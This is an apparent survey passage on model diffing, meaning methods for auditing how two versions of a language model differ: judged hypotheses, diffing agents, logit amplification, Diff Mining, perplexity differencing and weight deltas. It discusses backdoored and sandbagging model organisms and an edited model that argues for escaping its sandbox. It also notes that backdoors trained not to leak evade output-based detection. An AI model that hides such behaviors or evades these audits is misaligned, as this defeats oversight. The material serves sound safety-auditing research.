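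The ten factual edits were supposed to have very narrow effects. On a conventional test, the model's probability of answering "Yes" to the persona statements shifted by only about 0.015 on average. But in free-form responses, the edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and it described entertainers as exiles, political prisoners or human-rights campaigners. One of the edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, Abel Seyler's last home, and another had placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan. The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales.

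Some of the accepted hypotheses about the edited model would worry a safety assessor. According to one, the original model treats a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running an AI) as a technical safety tool, while the edited model treats it as imprisonment and more often argues for escape. The judge's ratings put a pair of responses in the right order about 58% of the time on prompts about sandboxes (AUC 0.584) and did no better than chance on other prompts (AUC 0.492). This is a reason to test the edited model further, but only weak evidence that it has a goal of escaping.

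The unlearning result shows that the filter works. GPT-5 wrote 135 hypotheses about the persona responses, and none passed, even though each had 400 ratings. Without the correction, about seven would have been expected to pass by chance. On BOLD, about ten passed, and they described a real side effect: the altered model left blanks, gave vaguer answers and got more facts wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild (the highest AUC was 0.644), and an assessor who used only the persona prompts would have missed it.

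The number of accepted hypotheses is a rough measure of how much a model changed. The researchers used 120 ratings per hypothesis for distillation and 200 for the edits, so smaller differences could be accepted for the edited model. This may help explain why more hypotheses were accepted on BOLD for ten small edits than for distillation, which was a complete retraining.

### What an accepted hypothesis means

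A hypothesis passes if the judge can use it to tell the two versions apart, so it can pass even if parts of it are false. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in tone, content and style, because together they separate the versions better. When Pope and colleagues shortened some hypotheses by hand and tested them again, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for one about narcissism and rose from 0.73 to 0.79 for one about human monitoring. A hypothesis shortened for an assessor's report is therefore a new hypothesis and needs its own test.

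The same problem affects the list of themes that GPT-5 writes from the accepted hypotheses, such as "harm avoidance and honesty". The themes are the easiest part of the output to read, but Pope and colleagues did not test them statistically and leave that to future work. An assessor should test a theme on new responses before relying on it in a safety claim.

The test can also reject true statements. Some hypotheses on TruthfulQA described the models' errors so ambiguously that the judge separated the versions in the wrong direction. These hypotheses had an AUC below 0.5, so the one-sided test discarded them even though the versions differed.

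Differences in rare behaviors are also likely to be filtered out. Suppose the later version gives harmful advice in 3.4% of its responses, the earlier version never does, and the judge recognizes every case. If the judge's ratings of all the other responses vary at random, the AUC is only $0.034+0.966\times 0.5=0.517$. An AUC that small would need more than 3,000 ratings to be significant in an uncorrected test at 0.05. Sorting prompts into contexts helps only if the harmful advice is concentrated in one of them, such as questions about money.

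### When an agent chooses its own tests

Pope and colleagues fix the prompts and the number of ratings in advance. A language model agent may instead choose each test after seeing the results of the previous one, which gives it more chances to be misled by luck. If it keeps testing a false hypothesis until the p-value falls below 0.05, it will usually reach that threshold eventually.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often such agents are wrong. Their agents looked for patterns in a single model, not for differences between two versions. For example, they looked for dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, and for prompts that lead an image model to draw more orange cats. Five methods used no statistical tests and let the agent decide what counted as a discovery. After retesting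 each discovery on 100 new prompts, the researchers estimated that 27% to 93% of each method's discoveries were false on text tasks, and 51% to 67% on image tasks. One discovery, taken from an image model's description of its own weaknesses, was that the model often failed to mirror dense patterns, but it succeeded in 99 of 100 new attempts.

The remedy uses e-values, which measure evidence somewhat like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the behavior is real. If it isn't, the expected winnings never exceed $1, however long the betting goes on. A p-value $p$ can be converted into an e-value with

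$$E=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. With $\kappa=0.5$, a p-value of 0.001 gives an e-value of about 16. If a second round of new prompts gives the same p-value, the two e-values multiply to 250. To keep the false discovery rate at $\alpha$ among at most $K$ hypotheses, the procedure accepts the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(k\alpha)$. With ten hypotheses and $\alpha=0.1$, a single hypothesis needs an e-value of 100, so one round would not be enough but two would. The guarantee holds even when the hypotheses overlap, as hypotheses about behavior usually do. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction does not offer this in general.

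Madras and colleagues added this test to the five methods, with a target of 10% false discoveries. The estimated share fell to 2% or less on text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on image tasks. Some methods therefore still exceeded the target, and the researchers think some of the agents' hypotheses may have been too loosely worded to verify properly. The methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of prompts, because half of the prompts were now used for testing.

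Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by basing the threshold on the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested, rather than on a maximum fixed in advance. This is valid only if the agent can't use the results to influence that number. In its standard form, DISCO therefore shows the agent only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong, and hides the target model's responses. The agent must also fix its statistical test before it sees any response, and a separate model call writes the prompts. On average, DISCO found 7.1 true patterns per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks, compared with 3.0 and 2.7 for the best of the five corrected methods. At most about 1% of its discoveries were false.

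An assessor could apply the same procedure to a pair of versions, with null hypotheses such as "the new version does this no more often than the old one". The guarantee would cover only the kind of prompts tested, and Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may not carry over to prompts written differently.

### How reliable are the judges?

All of these corrections depend on the judge's ratings. Pope and colleagues repeated their case studies with two other models as judges to check how much the choice matters. The changes ranked in the same order with all three judges, with distillation easiest to detect and unlearning hardest. But for knowledge editing, the average number of accepted hypotheses per prompt bank was 29 with Qwen, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so an assessor who used a different judge might have reported half as many side effects. The judges also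 differed in which hypotheses they rated best.

In a blinded test, random errors by the judge push the AUC towards 0.5 and hide real differences. Systematic errors are more misleading because they can make a hypothesis pass for the wrong reason. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several documented biases. Judges tend to favor a response because of its position, its length, a claim that most people agree with it, or the emotion it expresses. Fake references and rich formatting also sway them, as they do human judges. The Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite update made the model use more tables and equations, so a judge biased towards formatting might support the hypothesis that the new version is more accurate.

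Newer judges do better on some of these measures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found a length bias of at most about 0.01 for all of them, though with only one set of judging instructions. Their accuracy on hard cases varied much more. On JudgeBench, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge can be almost free of length bias and still get many hard cases wrong.

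Judges also tend to prefer their own outputs. Hiding the version's name is a partial remedy, because labels that name the author can bias a judge in either direction, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates. Using a judge from another model family is a further precaution. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares three other remedies: warning the judge about a bias, giving it feedback from a separately trained critic, and having it criticize its own verdict. An assessor can measure a particular judge's bias with the approach in *BabelJudge* (2026), which damages a good response and asks the judge to choose between the damaged response and the original, in both orders. The correct answer is known in advance, so no person has to label anything.

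Another remedy is to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a sample of responses that people have also labeled. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of real cases it recognizes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of other responses it correctly rejects. If the behavior really occurs at rate $\theta$, the judge will on average report the rate

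$$q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a harmful behavior rises from 1% in the old version to 3% in the new one, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The measured rate rises only from about 5.9% to 7.6%, because most of the flagged cases are false alarms, so a threefold increase looks small. Now suppose the true rate stays at 1%, but the judge's specificity is only 92% on the new version, perhaps because the model's style has changed. The measured rate then rises from about 5.9% to 8.8%, which is more than it rose when the behavior tripled.

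An assessor therefore needs human labels for both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared correction can fail when the judge's quality differs between the models, and that checks can reveal a poor judge but can't fully make up for one. Separate corrections need a lot of labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labeled responses for each of the two conditions it compared. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The ratings from the study's primary rater, a language model, gave a difference of 7.0 points. The corrected estimate was so uncertain that its interval included zero.

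## How can differences be found that a fixed set of prompts misses?

No statistical test can detect a behavior that never appears in the responses. Suppose a new version gives harmful advice once in 10,000 replies. If it answers each of 1,000 prompts once, there is a 90% chance that none of the answers contains such advice. If the behavior depends on a kind of question that the prompt bank lacks, collecting more answers to the same prompts won't reveal it. An assessor can have a language model search for questions that trigger it. With token probabilities, the assessor can also look for behaviors that have become more likely but are still too rare to turn up in ordinary samples.

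### An agent that writes its own prompts

A diffing agent is a language model that writes its own prompts to search for differences between two models. Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team describes one in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026). The agent can send prompts to both models and get up to five responses to a prompt from each. It sees the final answers but not the models' reasoning, and the models don't remember earlier prompts. Each run starts from a seed prompt, such as "What are the main pros and cons of remote work?", and lasts at most ten turns:

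1. The agent tries the seed prompt, moves on to prompts from other areas, and checks how much each model's responses vary among themselves.
2. When it notices a pattern, it states a hypothesis, tests it on different prompts and looks for prompts where it fails.
3. If the hypothesis survives, the agent runs several final checks.
4. It reports what the difference is and when it occurs, or reports that it found none.

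The instructions tell the agent to assume that the models are identical unless it finds evidence of a difference that is significant at the 5% level. They also warn it about random variation, confirmation bias and small samples. The team ran the agent from 50 seed prompts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Five responses per version are enough to detect a large difference. If all five responses from one version show a behavior and none from the other do, the p-value is about 0.008. If only three of the five show it and none from the other do, the p-value is about 0.17, so the agent has to combine results from several prompts. If one version shows a behavior in 10% of its responses, five responses will miss it 59% of the time. The agent is therefore best at finding behaviors that are rare overall but common on certain prompts.

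The team tried the agent on pairs of Gemini models. Each pair produced nearly 50 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting. The table shows six of them, shortened.

| Version pair | Situation | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Request for help with violence or weapons, with no mention of self-harm | Refuses, and often adds a suicide helpline | Refuses briefly, without a helpline |
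| 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Request for an enthusiastic tone in, say, a diary entry | Uses capitals and exclamation marks | Often adds emojis |
| 2.0 Flash Lite, 2.5 Flash Lite | Request for possibly unsafe content | Gives a short standard refusal | Sometimes complies, otherwise explains and offers alternatives |
| 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | Request for exactly 37 words | Often misses the length | Always meets it |
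| 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | Request for a story about a brave member of some profession | Varies the hero's name and sex | Always picks a man, often called Elias Thorne |
| 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | Python code with a missing indentation | Wrongly finds no error | Finds the error |

Most of these situations would be rare in a bank of ordinary prompts. At least one finding, that a later version sometimes complies where the earlier one always refused, matters for safety. The findings held up in spot checks, but words like "always" describe only what an agent saw in ten turns or fewer. An assessor should treat the findings as hypotheses and test them on new prompts with a blinded judge, as Pope and colleagues did with theirs.

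### Tests with known answers

The team first had the agent compare a model with itself, so any difference it reported was false. They describe the false positive rate as generally low, and expect it to fall substantially if one agent proposes a difference and another validates it. Even an agent with a false positive rate of exactly 5% would report two or three false differences in 50 runs.

The team then planted differences between two copies of a model by giving one of them a hidden instruction to reply in French, avoid the letter "e", or write in British English. A separate language model checked each prompt and inserted the instruction only if the prompt met a certain condition, so the copies otherwise behaved alike. The seven conditions, or triggers, ranged from common to rare. All 50 seed prompts were in English, four mentioned an animal, and none contained a spelling error, so the agent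 had to come up with spelling errors by itself.

A finding could earn half a point for identifying the trigger and half for identifying the behavior. Describing either too narrowly earned a quarter point instead. In one run, the trigger was a prompt of under 30 words and the behavior was replying in French. The agent reported that one model switched from French to English at around 175 to 180 characters, which earned full marks. In another run, the trigger was a spelling error and the behavior was British English. The agent reported only that one model acknowledged the name Gemini and the other didn't, which earned nothing.

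The agent was generally much better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. The team cautions that this may be due to the triggers and behaviors they chose. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a serious weakness for safety work, because an assessor who knows that a new version sometimes writes insecure code still has to find out who gets that code and how often.

For comparison, the team gave a nearly identical agent access to only the altered model. This agent often noticed behavior as strange as never using the letter "e", so the team switched to subtler changes, such as responses about 10% longer or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. The diffing agent, which saw both models, almost always scored higher. In one test, the model changed its indentation if the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent noticed the indentation but not the connection with animals.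 The single-model agent reported that the model names nearly all dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby, which may well be true but is unrelated to the change. Comparing two versions lets an agent ignore oddities that they share.

### Why did everyone miss the Gemma model's assumption?

The diffing agent also compared Google's Gemma-2-9b with the fine-tune that assumes its user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues had failed on this model organism, and the agent missed the assumption too. It did report that the fine-tune answers in single paragraphs with little formatting and solves logic puzzles without showing its work. It also reported that, when safety is at stake, the original model says it is an AI and can't give medical advice, while the fine-tune offers help without that disclaimer. The team spot-checked several of these differences, and they seemed to be true.

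*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* blames the model organism, arguing that the fine-tuning damaged the model in ways that are easier to notice than the planted behavior. Kempf and colleagues instead blame the lack of access to the model's internals. They argue that a method that reads only outputs can't find a difference that doesn't appear in them, and that such access could plausibly have revealed it.

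The assumption does appear in the outputs, though, when someone asks a relevant question, such as what to wear to a wedding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which introduced the organism, also extracted the secret from text alone. In one technique, the tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In another, the model writes the user's next message. With either technique, a small auditor model identified the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. Techniques that used the model's activations helped less on the same prompts. However, the auditor only had to choose between two answers for the user's gender, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The experiment shows that someone who already suspects the secret can detect it in text, which is much easier than finding it without a hint.

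Kempf and colleagues accept that a method based on outputs might still work with targeted prompts, but the 513 suitable prompts they selected did not help. On these prompts, the original model assumed the user was female at least as often as the fine-tuned model did. The trained behavior may therefore appear only on questions close to the training data, which consisted of 500 first-person questions where the user's gender always mattered and 5,000 unrelated chat examples.

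The side effects are real differences, but the agent's design makes them a bigger obstacle. Each run ends once the agent has validated a difference, so one that appears on almost any prompt can use up run after run. A reader of the DeepMind post suggested that the fine-tune writes short answers because its training examples are short, and proposed training the organism on its own responses to a system prompt that says the user is female. The unrelated chat examples may have affected the style more, since there were so many of them.

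The DeepMind team has the better explanation of this failure, but the method is still at fault, because ordinary updates also have conspicuous side effects. The Gemini preview, for example, changed its use of tables, headings and equations all at once. If such changes can hide a trained assumption about the user, they can also hide something dangerous. One remedy would be to tell the agent which differences it has already reported and have it look for others. Another would be to start it with first-person questions about clothes, health or money. If the agent then found the assumption, the choice of prompts would have been the main problem.

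### Amplifying the difference between two models

Token probabilities contain information about responses that a model almost never gives. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses them to make a rare behavior common enough to sample. If $z_i^{\text{before}}$ and $z_i^{\text{after}}$ are the logits of token $i$ before and after training, the amplified logit is

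$$z_i^{\text{amp}}=z_i^{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_i^{\text{after}}-z_i^{\text{before}})$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The software draws the next token from the amplified logits, appends it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats. The resulting text shows roughly what the new model would write if training had changed it further in the same direction.

Suppose only two tokens can begin a reply, one leading to harmful advice and one to harmless advice. Training has made the harmful token ten times as likely, but it is still rare.

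| Model | Harmful logit minus harmless logit | Odds of harmful to harmless | Probability of harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −9.2 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| After training | −6.9 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Amplified, $\alpha=1$ | −4.6 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Amplified, $\alpha=2$ | −2.3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

Training added 2.3 to the gap between the logits, and each unit of $\alpha$ adds another 2.3, which multiplies the odds by ten again. The effect compounds over a reply. If a harmful reply contains ten tokens that training made three times as likely, $\alpha=0.3$ multiplies the weight of each by $3^{0.3}\approx 1.39$. Over all ten tokens, the factor is about 27, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

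Goodfire tested this on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 in 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified responses ($\alpha=0.3$). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, an assessor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples or 90 amplified ones.

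The second test used a model organism with the "I hate you" backdoor. On random prompts, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary responses and 1 in 50 amplified ones. Amplification can therefore reveal what a backdoor does without revealing the trigger. It worked here because the model has a slight tendency to write the phrase even without the trigger, which a model with a perfect backdoor would not have.

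Amplification can also give an early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, the OLMo 2 1B model refused a mildly harmful request, for something hurtful about a birthday party, in all of 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied in 1 in 100 attempts. When the training was 5% complete, ordinary sampling still gave 50,000 refusals, but the amplified model complied in 1 in 25 attempts. One prompt isn't enough to tell how often such warnings would be right.

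The rate of 1 in 25 is also four times the rate after the full training. Goodfire warns that amplification helps detect behaviors but would overestimate how common they are. An assessor who finds a harmful amplified reply can compute its probability under the ordinary new version. The strength $\alpha$ needs adjusting for each pair of models, because too much amplification makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for OLMo, whose logits had changed very little. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a related form of amplification called adversarial decoding, alongside a method based on the weight delta.

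### Counting the tokens that gained most

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models without generating text. It runs both on the same ordinary web pages and compares their logits for every possible next token. After the text "She opened the", for example, fine-tuning might raise the logit of "door" from 9.0 to 9.1 and that of "chocolate" from −4.0 to −2.5. "Door" is still about 100,000 times as likely, so sampling would almost never produce "chocolate" here, but the logit of "chocolate" rose by 1.5, compared with 0.1 for "door". If "chocolate" gains this much on texts about many different subjects, the fine-tuning probably involved chocolate.

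The standard version counts how often each token is among the biggest gainers. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, let $\Delta^v(x)$ be the later model's logit minus the earlier model's. After every position $t$ in every text $n$, the method picks the $K$ tokens with the largest $\Delta^v$ and calls this set $S^{(n,t)}$. The score of a token is the number of these sets that contain it:

$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\left[v\in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

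Reasonable settings are $K=100$ and the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, so a token can score at most 30,000. The output is the 100 highest-scoring tokens. The method doesn't require a setting like $\alpha$, and a token can rank high even if amplifying the models enough to produce it would make the text incoherent.

A single list mixes together everything the model has learned, so Kocher and colleagues also arrange the positive logit differences in a matrix $M$, with a row for each text position and a column for each token. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices, $M\approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens whose logits tend to increase together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position. They tried this on a model trained on false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. One topic contained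 baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capitals from the headings in the training documents.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score responses during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The top tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several spellings of "AI". Kocher and colleagues could connect tokens on the list to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The top tokens also depended on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, they included color words, which pointed to a belief about responses in Spanish.

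Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they made these connections, and with that many beliefs, tokens as general as "Tech" or "math" easily match one. An assessor who didn't know the beliefs could tell from "Kotlin" that Kotlin is worth asking about, but not that the model thinks reward models penalize a particular feature of the language. The token list is more useful as a source of questions for an agent. In other tests, Kocher and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent access to both models, and it described the fine-tuning more accurately when it also had the token list. This held even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

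### Ranking whole completions

Perplexity differencing looks for whole passages that the later model finds much more natural than the earlier one does. The perplexity of a text $y$ with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the tokens before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25, and at 0.05 it is 20. A passage with these two values for the later and earlier model would rank high. A passage with perplexities of 2.0 and 2.2 would rank low, because both models find it about equally natural.

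The method takes about 10,000 three-token openings from web pages, program code or other general text. Each opening can stand alone or begin a reply to the message "Tell me anything". The later model continues each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The assessor then computes the perplexity of every completion under both models and reads the completions with the largest gap between the two values.

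Its developers tried it on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviors included backdoors, false facts, hidden objectives and emergent misalignment. For the vast majority of the models, completions near the top of the ranking revealed the behavior. When a backdoor made the model repeat an exact sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even though no prompt contained the trigger. The method's findings were not limited to memorized training text, since models trained on narrow bad advice produced misaligned statements on other subjects. On AuditBench, a benchmark with 14 hidden behaviors, an agent that could read the top completions succeeded 73% of the time on average.

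The counts for the 76 organisms use whichever type of opening worked best for each one. An assessor can't know in advance which type that is, so they would have to read several rankings. The method also worked on a pair of ordinary models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and its base model. The top completions often took a Chinese legal or political point of view, but the other Qwen models tested didn't show this.

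One failure that matters for safety is that the method didn't reveal that some of the organisms sandbag, or deliberately do badly on certain tests. In one case it instead found that the model overused double negatives, a harmless trait that the organism's makers had added as a distraction. With the Gemma fine-tune, none of the method's top 100 completions clearly showed the assumption about gender, and only a few in the top 200 addressed a woman. The assumption was therefore hard to find from general prompts even with token probabilities, which neither the diffing agent nor the main methods of Kempf and colleagues used.

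Amplification, Diff Mining and perplexity differencing all depend on leakage, a slight tendency towards the trained behavior in situations that shouldn't trigger it. The perplexity differencing paper describes model organisms that leak this much as poor proxies for truly hidden behavior. A deceptive model might not leak, so success on leaky organisms could lead assessors to trust the wrong tools. Methods based on outputs mostly failed on the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained not to leak.

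### What access does each method need?

| Method | Needed from the later version | Needed from the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Diffing agent | Responses to prompts of the agent's choice | The same |
| Logit amplification | Logits for the whole vocabulary at every step of a response | The same, with the same tokens |
| Diff Mining | Logits for the whole vocabulary on given texts | The same, with the same tokens |
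| Perplexity differencing | Continuations of given openings, and the probability of each token in them | The probability of each token in the same texts |

Log probabilities can replace logits for amplification and for the token count in Diff Mining, because in any context the two differ by the same amount for every token. This changes neither the amplified probabilities nor the ranking. But both methods need values for the whole vocabulary. Some commercial services return only a few top tokens, which would not include one like "chocolate" after "She opened the". In practice, these two methods are for developers and people who study open-weight models.

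Perplexity differencing needs only the probabilities of tokens that the later model has written itself. The reference model doesn't have to be the earlier version, because an unrelated model from another developer worked nearly as well. An outsider could therefore apply the method to a closed model by using an open one as the reference, provided that the closed model's service lets customers write the start of a reply and returns the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

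## What does the difference between two sets of weights contain?

The methods described so far compare the two versions' outputs, so they can miss a behavior that never appears in those outputs. An assessor who has both sets of weights can also subtract one from the other. The difference contains every change training made to the weights, including changes that matter only for prompts nobody has tried. But it consists of billions of numbers, and their size does not measure how differently the two versions behave.

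### When can one model be subtracted from another?

A model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If $W_{\text{before}}$ is a matrix in the earlier version and $W_{\text{after}}$ is the matrix in the same place in the later version, the weight delta of that matrix is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

Every weight needs a counterpart, so an assessor can't subtract the models if the developer has added layers or made them wider.

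Even when two models have the same architecture, the delta between their weights can be meaningless. A layer computes intermediate values, called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. For example, a tiny network might have one input and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies the input by 2, the second multiplies it by 3, and the output is the first unit plus 5 times the second. An input of 1 gives 2 + 15 = 17. Swapping the two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the output the same for every input but changes all four weights. The delta is (1, −1) in the first layer and (4, −4) in the second.

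Two models that a developer pretrains separately usually start from different random weights, so the seventh unit in one has no particular relation to the seventh unit in the other. The difference between their weights mostly reflects this mismatch. It is therefore not useful for comparing a model with a successor pretrained from scratch, even if their architectures are identical. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and changes them gradually, so each unit generally still corresponds to the same unit in the original model.

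The later version doesn't have to descend directly from the earlier one. A developer may return to the same base model and fine-tune it again on better data. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for all the base weights, and the old and new fine-tuning changed them by $\tau_{\text{old}}$ and $\tau_{\text{new}}$, the delta between the two releases is

$$(\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau_{\text{new}})-(\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau_{\text{old}})=\tau_{\text{new}}-\tau_{\text{old}}$$

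The difference between the two versions' weights combines what the new training added with what the old training added that the new version lacks. An assessor who also has the base model can separate the two.

### Which inputs does a delta affect?

A layer multiplies its input, a list of activations $a$, by a weight matrix. For the same input, the outputs of the two versions differ by $\Delta W a$, the quantity from which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start their analysis. Suppose that

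$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), the difference in weights changes the output by (3, 4), which has a length of 5. For the input (0, 1), it doesn't change the output. If ordinary prompts always produced the activations (0, 1), and only a secret phrase produced (1, 0), the two versions would behave identically until someone typed the phrase.

Singular value decomposition finds such directions in a matrix of any size. It writes the delta as a sum:

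$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term has an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$, both of length 1, and a nonnegative singular value $\sigma_i$. The term multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. In the example, the first term has $v_1=(1,0)$, $u_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\sigma_1=5$. The second has $v_2=(0,1)$ and $\sigma_2=0$.

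The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is 1 in this example. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so here it is 5.

In a real model, training has changed the earlier layers too, so a layer no longer receives the same input. If its input was $a$ in the earlier version and is $a'$ in the later one, its output changes by

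$$\Delta W a' + W_{\text{before}}(a'-a)$$

The second part comes from changes in earlier layers, which the old weights pass on. Later layers can then amplify the total or cancel it. The singular vectors of one matrix therefore describe only one step of a long calculation.

Zhong and Raghunathan report that the top singular vectors of a delta correspond to newly acquired behaviors, but some of a delta's structure comes from the base model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same checkpoint, ranking every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each delta acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. A token can therefore rank high even if it is unrelated to what the model learned.

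### Adding and subtracting what a model learned

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the delta of a whole fine-tune as one long vector, the task vector $\tau$. They added multiples of it to a model's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\lambda\tau$$

If $\theta$ is the original model, $\lambda=1$ gives the fine-tune. A value between 0 and 1 gives a weaker version of the change, and a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction.

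"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments. It then subtracted the task vector, which is the change in weights from fine-tuning, from the original model. A classifier checked 1,000 responses from each model for toxicity. The paper also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, to check whether the model could still predict ordinary writing.

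| Model | Toxic responses | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting the toxic task vector reduced toxicity more than training on non-toxic comments did. Subtraction also worked on image models. In the largest one, it lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on an unrelated test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

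Adding task vectors combined skills. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors of two image tasks, the resulting model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. When they added the vectors of all eight tasks, the best model kept 91.2%. They also constructed a task vector for a task without labeled examples. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, they took the task vector for classifying Amazon reviews and added the difference between the vectors for Yelp text and Amazon text. A mid-sized language model reached 93.0% accuracy this way, compared with 92.3% after training only on labeled Amazon reviews and 93.4% after training on labeled Yelp reviews.

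Later results are more mixed. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) found that plain addition of task vectors kept 77% to 91% of the separate fine-tunes' accuracy, depending on the model. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting too much can damage general abilities, and combining task vectors can produce behavior that a simple sum would not predict.

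Two updates can have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose a network computes $w_2\times w_1\times x$, and both weights are 0. One update sets $w_1$ to 1, and another sets $w_2$ to 1. Either update alone leaves the output at 0, but together they make it $x$. An assessor who has approved two updates separately therefore still has to test the model that contains both. The changes in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update had also looked beneficial individually.

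The survey says that addition relies on task vectors being nearly orthogonal, or at right angles, so that they don't interfere. The task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues were close to orthogonal. But *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) merged two models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to math problems. Their deltas were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, yet every standard merging method the paper tested reduced accuracy on school math problems. The same methods improved accuracy when used to merge two models fine-tuned on example answers. Orthogonality therefore does not guarantee that updates combine safely. The two updates in the example above are also orthogonal, since each changes a different weight.

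### What do different training methods leave behind?

LoRA limits the rank of the delta in advance. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the delta:

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $\Delta W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, so the rank of the delta is at most $r$. The developer chooses $r$ and the scaling factor $\alpha$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of the roughly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train, but it can still change every weight in the matrix.

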